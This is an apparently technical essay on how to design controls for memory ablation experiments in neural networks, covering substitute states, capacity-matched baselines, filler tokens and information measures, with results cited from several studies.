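Zero remains common in current work. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, which are small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a task, in five language models and six tasks. They set a circuit's components to zero, then repeated the experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. Their main protection against side effects is a control set: randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, equal in number and with the same mix of types. They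 define

necessity = (accuracy with the control set at zero − accuracy with the circuit at zero) / intact accuracy.

If zeroing disrupts every set of components of this size and mix equally, the subtraction removes that disruption. This is easier than finding a good null value, and a memory experiment could use it by zeroing a comparable pathway unrelated to memory. However, the disruption may not be equal, because zeroing changes a component with large outputs more than one with small outputs, and a circuit may contain more components with large outputs.

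Beating a random control also doesn't show that a component is specific to the task. When Li and Subramani selected whole attention heads and processing blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits, compared with 5.4 points under a second method of finding circuits. The circuits mattered for most of the tasks, but largely because they contained parts that every task needs. Similarly, replacing a memory with a random vector may ruin performance, while a real memory of something else works almost as well.

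### Why the mean is not enough

Replacing a memory unit's value with its mean, in order to remove what varies between trials, can also change something that doesn't vary. For example, a unit that is always +3 or −3, equally often, has a mean of 0, a value it never takes. If the next layer uses the unit's absolute value, that is 3 on every trial and so carries no information about which trial it is. Replacing the unit's value with the mean changes the absolute value from 3 to 0.

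Replacing a memory value with its mean is safe under narrow conditions. Li and Janson show that the mean minimizes the squared error in the output if the rest of the network is linear in the memory value, *f*(*X*, *a*) = *M*(*X*)*a* + *b*(*X*), and the multiplier *M*(*X*) is independent of the value that *a* replaces. In a real network, most of the computation after a memory read is strongly non-linear, and the mean can then be arbitrarily bad.

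Resampling restores +3 and −3, but the experimenter has to resample whole vectors. If a second unit always equals the first, the real states are (3, 3) and (−3, −3). Resampling each unit separately gives (3, −3) or (−3, 3) half the time. Each unit still takes its usual values, with the right mean and variance, but the network has never received either of these pairs.

### Matching size, spread and joint structure

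A vector's size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Averages of states tend to have small norms because differences between the states cancel, as in the ±3 example, so experimenters often rescale the averages. But if nearly everything has cancelled, rescaling only magnifies whatever direction happens to be left.

An experimenter can match either the norm of the substitute or the norm of the change, and the two can conflict. When a substitute *a* replaces the original read *r*, the size of the change is ‖*a* − *r*‖. This equals ‖*r*‖ if the substitute is zeros, and √2 × ‖*r*‖, about 41% more, if it is a donor state with the same norm as *r* but at right angles to it. A donor state can therefore perturb the network more than zeros do, even though its own norm is normal.

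In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's written reasoning uses the same internal features as its direct answer. They subtracted the shared features from the model's internal state and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Subtracting a larger vector might lower the probability whatever it represented, so one control subtracted unshared features chosen to make the removed vector equally large. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while this control and two others that used randomly selected features had effects close to zero.

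Wang and colleagues also removed the same number of features with the highest activations, whether shared or not. This did only marginally more damage than removing the shared features, and it gives a rough idea of how much damage removing that many features can do. A memory experiment could use both comparisons by changing an unrelated part of the state by the same amount, and by making the most disruptive change of that size.

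When rescaling is undesirable because it would alter the states, the experimenter can balance the samples instead. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six sets of facts in sequence. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal values to identify whether a name came from the first set or the last with over 90% accuracy. Recently learned names might have produced larger values or more confident answers, so the researchers balanced the distributions of such quantities and found that norms, losses and confidence did not fully explain the result.

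A simple way to balance two samples by norm is to sort them into bins. If real states have norms between 8 and 14 and candidate substitutes have norms between 10 and 18, the experimenter can divide the range into bins one unit wide, discard the bins that contain only one kind, and take equal numbers of both from each remaining bin. The comparison then covers only norms from 10 to 14, so it leaves out the most informative memories if they have the smallest norms.

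To match the spread of real states, a substitute must vary from trial to trial. One way to match their joint structure as well is to measure how the entries of real states vary together and draw artificial states with the same averages and pairwise correlations, but this can still produce states that the network never could. Suppose three units *u*, *v* and *w* are each +3 or −3, where *u* and *v* are independent and *w* = *uv*/3. All three means are 0, all variances are 9, every pairwise correlation is 0, and the norm is always √27. Three independent draws of ±3 match all of these figures, but half of them break the rule that fixes *w*. A later layer that depends on this rule would respond abnormally to those draws, even though the statistics match.

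A different check measures how close the substitute is to states that actually occurred. Tiwari and colleagues use the distance to the nearest memory read in training,

*d*(*v*) = min*ₘ* [1 − cos(*v*, *m*)],

where *m* runs over the training reads and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. It ignores norms, so an experimenter needs to check those separately.

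### Replacing the read in video models

Tiwari and colleagues leave the whole memory system running and change only the vector that it delivers. The query, the selected entries, their number and timing, the weights and all earlier computation stay the same. Let *S*(*v*) be the score with vector *v* and *S*₀ the score in a reference condition without memory content. Benefit recovery is

ρ(*v*) = (*S*(*v*) − *S*₀) / (*S*(correct) − *S*₀).

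Recovery is 1 if the substitute works as well as the correct memory and 0 if it works no better than the reference. For error measures, where lower is better, both differences change sign. The researchers leave values above 1 or below 0 as they are and compute recovery only when the correct memory helps.

In their main system, the small trained pathway connects the memory bank to DINO-WM, a frozen model that predicts image features rather than pixels. The model is tested when the camera returns to a place it has seen before, and the error is the cosine distance between the model's prediction and the features recorded on the earlier visit. Across 933 revisits in Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people doing skilled activities, the error was 0.851 without memory and 0.456 with the correct memory. An ordinary ablation would include only these two conditions, and researchers would conclude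 from it that the model remembers places.

The substitutes suggest otherwise. The table also includes V-JEPA 2, a second frozen video model with the same kind of memory.

| Vector delivered | Recovery, DINO-WM on Ego-Exo4D | Recovery, V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of training reads | 100% | 98.1% |
| Mean of a sample of training reads, rescaled to normal size | 99% | 98.3% |
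| Artificial read with the statistics of training reads | 97% | – |
| Real memory from another scene | 93% | 100% |
| Learned constant | 40% | – |
| Random direction | 1% | 26.1% |
| Zero | 0% | −5.4% |

The mean of the training reads works as well as the correct memory, even though it contains nothing about the video being tested. On Ego-Exo4D, real memory from another scene does slightly worse than the mean, which is consistent with it supplying some false detail. In a smaller test with 100 revisits, replacing up to ten reads in a row reduced recovery from 102% to 89% with the wrong scene's memory, while the mean remained fully effective.

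The mean of training reads recovered 101% on 7-Scenes, where training and testing used different rooms. In a separate comparison across datasets, it recovered 102% on Ego-Exo4D. On TUM, a collection of indoor recordings, it recovered 70%, with an interval from 59% to 94%. The correct memory may contribute something beyond the mean on TUM, but the test has only two recordings, so the size of any such contribution is very uncertain.

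Tiwari and colleagues checked whether the wrong memories on Ego-Exo4D worked because the scenes looked alike. They trained the pathway separately on visually distinctive activities, such as making sushi, and on more generic ones, such as basketball. The difference between using correct and wrong memories was similarly small in both. Changing the number of retrieved entries or the size of the store didn't produce a clear difference either.

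Tiwari and colleagues trained a single constant vector to reduce the error on training revisits, and it recovered only 40% of the gain. They correctly take this as evidence that not every fixed input can produce the full gain. However, the mean of the training reads is also a fixed input, delivered at the same point, and it recovers all of it. By Li and Janson's argument, the best constant can't be worse than the mean on the data used to fit it, so the search for the constant probably got stuck. Starting from the mean might have avoided this. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about what a constant can do, and a poorly fitted "optimal" constant can make a memory look more specific than it is.

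### Distance and direction

Tiwari and colleagues propose that a vector with no information about the scene helps through representation repair. In their account, the frozen model's predictions go wrong in a similar way on many trials, and a typical memory vector corrects this whichever place it came from. If so, recovery should fall as the vector gets further from the reads that the pathway received in training.

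The replacement vectors started at the mean of the training reads and moved away from it in steps. Recovery fell steadily from 102% at a distance of 0.002 from the nearest training read to 1% at 0.97, which is nearly a right angle. None of these vectors contained information about the test scene, so losing such information can't explain the decline.

The drop in recovery could still have been due to the size of the injected vector. A gate, which is a learned number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the memory gets through. It stayed fully open while recovery fell from 102% to 32%, so it doesn't explain the early decline. With larger changes, though, the gate began to close and the injected vector shrank. So in a second test the researchers fixed the vector's norm at its usual value (335.0 on Ego-Exo4D and 346.6 on TUM) and changed only its direction.

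The table shows how much of the benefit remained as they rotated the vector further.

| Rotation | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-Exo4D | 101.4% | 29.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% | −0.3% |
| TUM | 65.3% | 14.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% | −0.3% |

Magnitude alone doesn't explain the gain. The test is weaker evidence for repair, because almost any useful vector would stop helping if its direction changed. The evidence for repair comes from the two tests together with the success of the mean. Tiwari and colleagues call repair only the best-supported explanation, for Ego-Exo4D in particular.

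The starting distance of 0.002 corresponds to an angle of under four degrees between the mean and the nearest real read. If training reads pointed in many different directions, their mean would probably not lie so close to any of them. Many of the reads may therefore be nearly parallel, in which case swapping a correct memory for a wrong one changes little of what the model receives. The low specificity would then come partly from the similarity of the reads, and not only from how the model uses them.

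The gate measurements also show why matching norms at one point is not enough. The random vector's norm was matched where it entered the pathway, but in a test on 100 revisits, the pathway turned correct memories into a vector of norm 328.5 and random ones into a vector of norm 23.6, which the half-closed gate cut to 13.8. Zeros ended up at a norm of 0.5. The random and zero controls recovered nothing on Ego-Exo4D, but so little signal got through that they can't show by themselves that the right direction matters. The fixed-norm rotation can test this because it sets the norm after the projection.

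### Systems that need the right content

WorldMem learned to use its memory during its own training, and the same audit gives a graded result for it. Tiwari and colleagues tested 1,000 cases and scored the generated Minecraft frames by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely they match the true frames.

| Content delivered | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 21.4 | 100% |
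| Another place in the same trajectory | 20.9 | 94.1% |
| Average content from the same scene | 17.8 | 62.3% |
| Different trajectory and landscape | 16.0 | 43.7% |
| Zero | 11.9 | 0% |

A memory of the wrong place is nearly as good as the right one if it comes from the same journey, so most of the benefit seems to come from broad context such as the landscape. An average of many stored frames does much worse than a single wrong frame, although it comes from the same scene. Missing information about the exact place can't be the whole reason, because the wrong frame lacks that too. This looks like the ±3 problem on a larger scale, since the average may not resemble any of the stored frames. In DINO-WM, where the average is close to a real read, averaging didn't cause this harm.

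SAM 2 outlines a chosen object and follows it through a video. It keeps a spatial memory of earlier frames and outlines, and a more compact summary of the object called the object pointer. Tiwari and colleagues replaced one or both at a single frame with those from other videos. They used ten sequences from DAVIS, in which the object is usually visible, and 100 events from MOSEv2, in which the object vanishes for at least five frames and comes back. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of the predicted region with that of its boundary.

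| Content delivered | DAVIS | MOSEv2, first frame after return |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 0.926 | 0.459 |
| Wrong object pointer | 0.927 | 0.385 |
| Wrong spatial memory | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Both wrong | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| Average of donor spatial memories | 0.126 | 0.003 |
| Zero spatial memory | 0.173 | 0.036 |

A wrong or averaged spatial memory does not work in place of the correct one. On DAVIS, a wrong memory recovered about 1% of the correct memory's benefit over a zeroed memory. Performance clearly collapsed in eight of the ten sequences, and in the other two the current frame was enough to identify the object. The pointer matters only when the model has to find the object again. In the 49 MOSEv2 events where the intact model did so, a wrong pointer lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.757.

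Some of this collapse may be spoofing. The donor object comes from a different video, so the wrong memory describes something that isn't in the frame, and SAM 2 usually lost its target rather than outlining another object. On MOSEv2, SAM 2 did slightly better with a zeroed memory than with the wrong one. But deleting the memory would probably also do great harm, because the model would have little else to show it which object to follow. The conclusion that SAM 2 needs the right spatial memory doesn't depend on how much of the collapse comes from spoofing and how much from losing the right memory.

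### What a changed read can measure

All these recovery figures depend on the reference. WorldMem can't run without its memory interface in this test, so zero content serves as *S*₀, but zeros may be worse than no memory at all, as they were by a small margin in V-JEPA 2. Suppose WorldMem would have scored 15 without memory, rather than the 11.9 it scored with zeros. Memory from the wrong place in the same trajectory would then recover 92% instead of 94%, but memory from a different landscape would recover 16% instead of 44%. A reference that is too low inflates low recoveries most, and these are the ones that matter for deciding whether generic content helps.

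Replacing one read measures a direct effect with the past held fixed, as does switching a memory off only at the final query. That effect can outlast the intervention. In the MOSEv2 test, SAM 2 used its own memory again from the second frame after the object's return. Over the first five frames, its overlap with the true region averaged 0.321 after a wrong spatial memory and 0.520 after the correct one. Without the first frame, where the scores were 0.000 and 0.435, the averages over the other four are about 0.40 and 0.54. The wrong read still lowered overlap in these later frames, presumably because SAM 2 stores its own outlines and consults them again.

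A recurrent network needs one more precaution because its state also carries information about the current input. In Dai and colleagues' robot arms, the camera image reaches the layer that chooses an action only through the recurrent layer, so replacing the newly computed state *h*ₜ would remove the current image as well as the past. The experimenter should instead replace the incoming state *h*ₜ₋₁ and let the network combine the substitute with the current image. A single replacement removes what the network had stored up to that moment, but the network can then start accumulating information again. Replacing the state at every step, as in the test that Dai and colleagues describe, prevents the network from carrying anything forward.

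## Matching parameters, training and computation

Placebo notes and substitute states test a network whose weights were fixed after training with the memory in place. That training did not require the network to learn another way of doing the task. It is therefore easy to confuse how much a trained system loses when its memory is disabled with how well a system with the same resources could have done if it had never had the memory.

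### Disabling a memory and training without one

The two answers can differ greatly. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, DeepSeek's memory module for language models. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the module fetches those rows from a very large table. A gate then controls how much of the result enters the network. Training fills the table, which then stays fixed, so Engram is a memory in the broad sense that includes weights. The same logic of comparison applies to a memory bank that a system fills while running.

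A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 50.7 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a separately trained model of the same size without Engram scored 48.8. When the researchers suppressed Engram's output in a trained model, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score. If this was the same model that scored 50.7, its score fell to about 14.7, less than half the 33.0 scored by a plain network with under a sixth of the parameters.

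Let *S*ₒₙ be the score with the memory, *S*ₒff the score of the same trained system with the memory disabled, and *S*ₙₑᵥₑᵣ the score of a matched system that never had one. Then

loss from disabling = *S*ₒₙ − *S*ₒff = 50.7 − 14.7 = 36.0

gain over the matched system = *S*ₒₙ − *S*ₙₑᵥₑᵣ = 50.7 − 48.8 = 1.9.

The other 34.1 points come from knowledge that training stored in the table but could have stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the disabling test that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge, though they warn that the test puts the network in a condition absent from training. Their conclusion may well be true of the trained model, but it doesn't show that a model needs such a table to store those facts. On C3, a reading test where the supplied text contains the answer, the model kept 93% of its score with the table disabled. By the same arithmetic, the loss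 is about 4.5 points, close to the 3.5-point gain over the matched model.

Text notes can show the same pattern. Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, trained a small language model to write notes to itself while reading a story about who has which object and where. Barring the trained model from writing notes caused a drastic drop in accuracy, which they attribute to the unfamiliar condition. A model trained without notes answered 92.4% of questions correctly when these needed one or two facts, as in training, so most of those questions don't require notes. On questions that combined four facts, it answered only 37.4% correctly, compared with 97.8% for the model with notes. This four-fact comparison is much better evidence that the notes are useful than the drop caused by barring them.

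Comparing models with and without notes still requires a check on training data, because the notes contain questions and answers. The 10,000 training stories with notes held about 80,000 question-answer pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore trained the model without notes on sixteen times as many stories, which gave it about twice as many pairs, but it still performed far worse than the model with notes.

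Researchers should disable the memory to find where a deployed model stores its knowledge, but train a matched system without one to decide whether to build a memory into the next model. In terms of the potential value defined by Lin and colleagues, retraining gives each condition a reader suited to it, which usually shrinks the shortfall *G*(∅) that inflates the effect measured by a disabling test.

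### Building the matched system

A capacity-matched ablation takes five steps:

1. Replace the memory with a module that takes the same place in the network but cannot hold the information in question. For the robot, this could be a set of layers that see only the current camera image.
2. Give the replacement as many parameters as the memory module, including the layers that write and read the memory. Count the parameters used on each token separately from the total.
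3. Train both systems on the same data in the same order, with the same total computation. Include the cost of any other model or search that supplies training targets.
4. Equalize the computation at test time, which depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the work per token.
5. Tune both systems equally. Each should get the same number of attempts at choosing settings such as the learning rate, with the choice made on separate data, and the final training should be repeated from several random starting points.

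The last step is easy to get wrong, because identical settings may not suit both networks equally well. A learning rate that works for a network with a memory may be too high for one without. Researchers who expect the network with a memory to do better should, if anything, favour the network without one. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) favoured the weaker condition in this way in an experiment on extra tokens in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. That condition trained unstably with the original settings, so they changed the settings for it and trained it for five times as many passes through the data.

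The robot's task provides a check on the first step, because a robot without memory cannot score above the 25% it gets by guessing, however much capacity it has. If the retrained robot scores 40%, it is getting information about the past in some other way, such as from the position in which it was left standing.

### Equal parameters, unequal computation

The number of parameters measures how much a network can store in its weights, and computation measures how many operations it performs with them. The table compares four modules that each take in eight numbers and return eight, ignoring small extras such as the computation needed to find a row.

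| Module | Parameters | Multiplications per read |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with 1,000 rows of 8 numbers | 8,000 | 0 |
| Two ordinary layers, from 8 units to 500 and back to 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Learned bank of 500 keys and 500 values, averaged by similarity | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| The same bank, filled while the system runs | 0 | 8,000 |

The first three modules have the same number of parameters, but the lookup table only copies one row. If it performs worse than the ordinary layers, the reason may be that it does no computation. The last module has no parameters of its own, so a researcher who matched only parameters would replace it with nothing and remove 8,000 multiplications.

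In real systems, the gap between the number of parameters stored and the number used per token can be larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules. Each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens, with eight tables for each length, about 16 million rows per table and 256 numbers per row. One token therefore fetches 2 × 3 × 8 × 256 = 12,288 numbers, or about one in 16 million of those stored.

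Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by matching both the total number of parameters and the number used per token. Their baseline is a mixture of experts, a network with many blocks that uses only a few of them for each token. To make room for Engram, they cut the blocks from 72 to 55 and gave the 5.7 billion freed parameters to its table. Each token still used six blocks. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

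The measured benefit of memory depends on how many parameters are moved into the table. In smaller models, the researchers varied the share of inactive parameters assigned to it. The best share was 20–25%, which lowered the prediction loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 at the larger of two scales. With about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as with none, so a single comparison at that share would have suggested that the memory was useless. But searching for the best share also tunes the memory system, and the researchers tried different positions for the module as well. The baseline's design should therefore be tuned to a comparable extent.

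Engram beat the matched model by 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table saves the network's early layers from assembling names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" out of separate tokens. In support, they found that Engram's internal values at layer 5 most resembled the baseline's at about layer 12. If they are right, much of the benefit arises because Engram does the same amount of computation as the matched model but uses less of it to recognize phrases, leaving more for other work. Capacity matching correctly attributes this benefit to the module, but the benefit is different from being able to recall more facts.

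Researchers can also match one kind of memory against another. *MoME* (2026) compares three kinds of lookup memory attached to the same small language model, each with 151 million memory parameters and 3 × 10¹⁸ training operations. Because the memories are the same size, the comparison is informative about how they store and select entries, but it doesn't show what the network would gain from using the memory's parameters for something else.

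### Equal state size

Recurrent networks must also be matched on a third quantity, the number of values they carry from one step to the next. A plain recurrent network with *n* units and *m* inputs has about *n*(*n* + *m*) parameters and carries *n* values. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design with gates that control what it keeps, has four times as many parameters for the same *n* and carries two values per unit. With 100 inputs, the options for matching the two are as follows.

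| Network | Units | Parameters | Numbers carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 20,000 | 100 |
| LSTM with the same number of units | 100 | 80,000 | 200 |
| LSTM with the same parameters | 37 | about 20,300 | 74 |
| LSTM with the same state | 50 | 30,000 | 100 |

If the 37-unit LSTM forgets more than the plain network, the cause may be its smaller memory, which is only about three-quarters the size, rather than its gates. A fairer comparison uses the last row and adds 10,000 parameters to the plain network in layers that carry nothing from one time step to the next. Both networks should also store their state at the same numerical precision, because a 32-bit number can hold more information than an 8-bit one. A language model that keeps internal values for every earlier token has no fixed state size, so a comparison with a recurrent network should report the size of both memories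 at the text lengths tested.

Removing the recurrence raises the problem of idle weights again. If a researcher retrains a plain network with its state reset to zero before every step, half of its 20,000 parameters multiply zeros and contribute nothing. One way round this is to let both networks apply the same update twice to each input:

with memory: *u* = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), then *h*ₜ = *f*(*u*, *x*ₜ)

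without memory: *u* = *f*(0, *x*ₜ), then *h*ₜ = *f*(*u*, *x*ₜ)

Both networks use all of their weights in the second update. They have the same parameters, width and number of operations, but only the first network can carry anything over from earlier steps.

### Memory Decoder at Scale

A matched module may also contain the same information as the memory it replaces, and then the comparison measures something else. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, attach a second language model, which they call the memory, to a main model whose weights they freeze. Both read the same text, and the system mixes their predictions for the next token:

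*p*(*y*) = (1 − α) *p*ₘₐᵢₙ(*y*) + α *p*ₘₑₘ(*y*),

where α sets how much weight the memory gets.

The memory learns to imitate a search over text. For each position in a body of text, the researchers find the other passages that the network represents most similarly and record which token followed each one. If "binds" followed 60% of them and "cleaves" 40%, after weighting for similarity, the memory learns to predict both in those proportions. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next at that position. The memory is trained on both kinds of target, and afterwards the system no longer needs the search.

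To find out whether the gains came from this training or just from attaching a second model, the researchers trained another module in the ordinary way. It also had 1.7 billion parameters and used the same training text and amount of computation, and the system mixed in its predictions with the same formula. They tested both modules on BioInst, a set of biology tasks, and LawBench, a set of legal tasks.

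| Test and main model | No module | Ordinary module | Memory module | Gain from attaching the ordinary module | Further gain from memory training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioInst, 1.7B | 5.39 | 13.00 | 23.21 | 7.61 | 10.21 |
| BioInst, 8B | 4.82 | 11.31 | 20.02 | 6.49 | 8.71 |
| LawBench, 1.7B | 26.86 | 29.10 | 30.78 | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| LawBench, 8B | 32.67 | 37.98 | 41.91 | 5.31 | 3.93 |

Removing the memory from the smaller model would lower its BioInst score by 17.82 points. An ordinary module, used as the control, also provides 7.61 of those points, and the other 10.21 require the special training. On LawBench, the ordinary module provides more than half of the gain with both main models.

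Extra parameters and computation alone would have contributed none of the 7.61 points. The main model and the ordinary module both started as copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so an untrained module would have made the same predictions as the main model, and mixing them would have changed nothing, since (1 − α)*p* + α*p* = *p*. The gain must come from training the module on biology text and then mixing two models that differ. Mixing seems to matter a great deal. When Wei and colleagues trained the main model itself on the biology text, with the same budget as the memory, it scored 4.84 alone, slightly worse than before. A model trained in apparently the same way scored 13.00 when mixed with the original.

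The 10.21-point difference measures the effect of the training objective, so it isn't a measure of stored content either. Both modules were trained on the same biology text and differed only in what they had to predict. Part of the effect may come from stored content, since the memory module retains more of its training text. Given the first eight tokens of a training answer, it reproduced the next sixteen exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for an ordinarily trained model. When the researchers hid a four-word phrase instead, the figures were 56.5% and 22.6%. But learning from several plausible continuations may also make a module's predictions better calibrated, which could raise its scores without it storing any more facts.

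The training may also have been unequal. The search targets came from a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained on the biology text, so the memory module learned partly from a larger teacher, while the ordinary module had none. If the matched budget excludes the computation used to train that teacher and search the text, the memory module used more computation in total. A stricter control would train the ordinary module to imitate the teacher's predictions.

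Measuring the effect of a memory's content requires changing the training text while keeping the training objective fixed. Wei and colleagues trained memories of the same size on law and finance, which would suit this test. Attaching the law memory while the system answers biology questions would leave the parameter count, the type of training and the mixing formula unchanged. The resulting score could then be subtracted from the 23.21, although the law memory might also lower the score by predicting legal phrases.

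Calling a component a "memory" can obscure how much of a result comes from its size. In the paper's most striking result, a 6.9-billion-parameter memory raised the average score of a 410-million-parameter model from 29.86 to 37.34 over 17 tests. The memory began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary language model that scores 36.30 by itself. The difference between the small and large ordinary models therefore accounts for 6.44 of the 7.48 points gained. The remaining 1.04 points cover everything else, including a second round of training on 300 billion tokens.

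Wei and colleagues also report a closer match, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a memory of equal size scored 34.36, against 33.89 for an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model with the same total training budget. This 0.47-point advantage is smaller than the 1.60 points the first model loses when its memory is detached. The ordinary model did better on some tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage (65.09 against 63.30), and the model with memory did better on several that depend on facts.

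### Text as extra computation

The extra words in a text note also give a language model more computation. Researchers have tested whether models can use this computation by giving them filler tokens that carry no information, such as a row of dots.

The early results were mostly negative. In 2023, two studies found that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without. Lanchantin and colleagues inserted a meaningless token wherever their model would have written a note. This helped a little, but far less than real notes. The control is weak in the story task, because one token replaced a whole question and answer. It is properly matched in the chess task, where each note is a single token naming the piece about to move. The meaningless token again helped only slightly, while real notes raised accuracy in long games from 82.9% to 94.8%.

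Pfau and colleagues showed that filler can greatly improve a network's accuracy when training teaches the network to use it. Their small network received a list of digit groups and had to decide whether any three of them summed to zero modulo 10 in every position. With twelve groups, it reached 66% accuracy without filler, which is close to guessing, and 100% with it. The filler was a series of dots, which gave the network places to work out the sums of pairs. It learned to do this only when its training also included examples with those sums written out. On a slightly longer version of the task, a network trained with dots alone reached about 71%, no better than without filler.

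Some recent large models use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
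| Give a letter from a name that must be recalled | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Researchers who compare a long note with an empty prompt could easily mistake an effect of this size for the benefit of the note's contents. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones, by about 10 points on the first task, so the choice of filler matters even though none of the fillers contains a fact.

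Filler placed before the question gave no gain. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the processing of filler that precedes a question cannot depend on that question. Extra computation is therefore less of a concern for studies that put memories before the problem, as *VibeMemBench* does. But many agents read the task before opening their notes, so the notes come after the question, as did the filler that helped.

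A placebo in that position may still carry information inside the network. Brauer and colleagues took the internal values that DeepSeek V3 had computed at 100 dots for one problem and substituted them for the values at the dots in another. In 13% of 500 pairs, the model then gave the answer that followed from the first problem's fact. The model had used the dots, which mean nothing to a reader, to hold intermediate results.

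With other models and tasks, filler gives no benefit or lowers accuracy. *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall effect of filler across its benchmarks, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one test in which filler made of words such as animal names and colours cut a model's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers in the required format. On a different arithmetic task, no type of filler changed that model's score. The multiplication baseline was 99.3% rather than 90.6% when an outside company ran the model, which is another reason to run both arms of a memory comparison on the same service.

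These results make it unsafe to assume either that extra text helps or that it has no effect. The experimenter can measure its effect by adding a filler condition, matched to the notes in length and position, and subtracting the score with no notes from the score with filler. As with off-topic notes, it helps to try more than one kind of filler. Extra tokens also add delay, which matters in tasks where the world changes while the model works.

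### Removing random parts of the same size

Training a second large model often takes too much compute. Researchers can instead remove randomly chosen parts of the trained network, equal in number or size to the memory module, as a control similar to Li and Subramani's control sets.

The control is weaker than retraining because neither damaged network has adapted to the damage. It can show that the memory matters more to this network than an average part of the same size, but not how well a network could have done without a memory. Parts of the same size can also differ in importance, so a single random draw can be very misleading. Suppose that a network has 100 components, that two of them are essential for every task, and that the memory consists of ten others. A random set of ten from the whole network misses both essential components with probability (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 81%.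 Removing ten components would therefore seem harmless in about four draws out of five, but would make the network fail every task in the rest. The experimenter should use many draws and report the whole spread of results.

An alternative is to match the damage. The experimenter removes the memory from one copy of the network, then removes random parts from another copy until it has lost as much on a general measure, such as predicting ordinary text. The experimenter then compares the two copies on tests that should depend on memory. If the copy without its memory does clearly worse, general damage is unlikely to be the reason. If the general measure also depends heavily on the memory, however, the comparison will underestimate the memory's effect.

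With Engram's table disabled, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests and 81–93% on reading tests, which suggests that the table matters mainly for facts. But the tests may differ in how much any damage to the model lowers their scores. TriviaQA requires an exact answer, so a broken model scores about zero, while on a four-option reading test such as RACE it would still get 25% by guessing. That is 32% of the intact model's score of 78.2 on the harder version of RACE. Guessing alone is too small an effect to explain the gap. Randomly removing other parts of the model, with the same general damage, would show how much of the gap appears even with the table intact.

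Cheng and colleagues used the same idea to compare separately trained models. A model that predicts text better may also do better on long documents, whatever its design, so they took the Engram model after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, when its prediction loss equalled that of the finished baseline. Both models then received identical further training on long texts. When several facts were hidden in a long document, the Engram model found 97.0% of them, compared with 84.2% for the baseline. When only one fact was hidden, it did slightly worse, with 97.6% against 100%. Since the two models were equally good at predicting text before the further training, better prediction in general is unlikely to explain the large gain in finding several facts.

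## Matching information flow and timing

After matching parameters and computation, an experimenter still has to check what information the substitute memory delivers and how long that information takes to arrive. A donor memory can reveal the answer through the rule used to choose it. A slow memory takes up time that the agent regains when the memory is turned off.

### Volume, entropy and information

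The note "The user put the cup in drawer 3." has 33 characters, which normally take up 33 bytes, or 264 bits. This is its volume. If only the drawer number changes between trials, and all four numbers are equally likely, someone who knows the format can identify the note with two yes-or-no questions ("Is the number above 2?" and "Is it even?"). The note's entropy is therefore 2 bits. For any memory *M*,

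*H*(*M*) = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*),

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the memory has content *m*. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that an ideal questioner would need.

Entropy counts all variation, useful or not. If the note also records one of 64 equally likely times of day, its entropy rises to 8 bits, but the time doesn't help anyone find the cup. Mutual information counts only the bits that reduce uncertainty about the answer *A*. Since the robot also has its current observation *O*, the relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information,

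*I*(*M*; *A* | *O*) = *H*(*A* | *O*) − *H*(*A* | *O*, *M*).

*H*(*A* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the observation, and *H*(*A* | *O*, *M*) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the memory. With the drawers shut, the real note reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 0, so it carries 2 bits of information about the answer.

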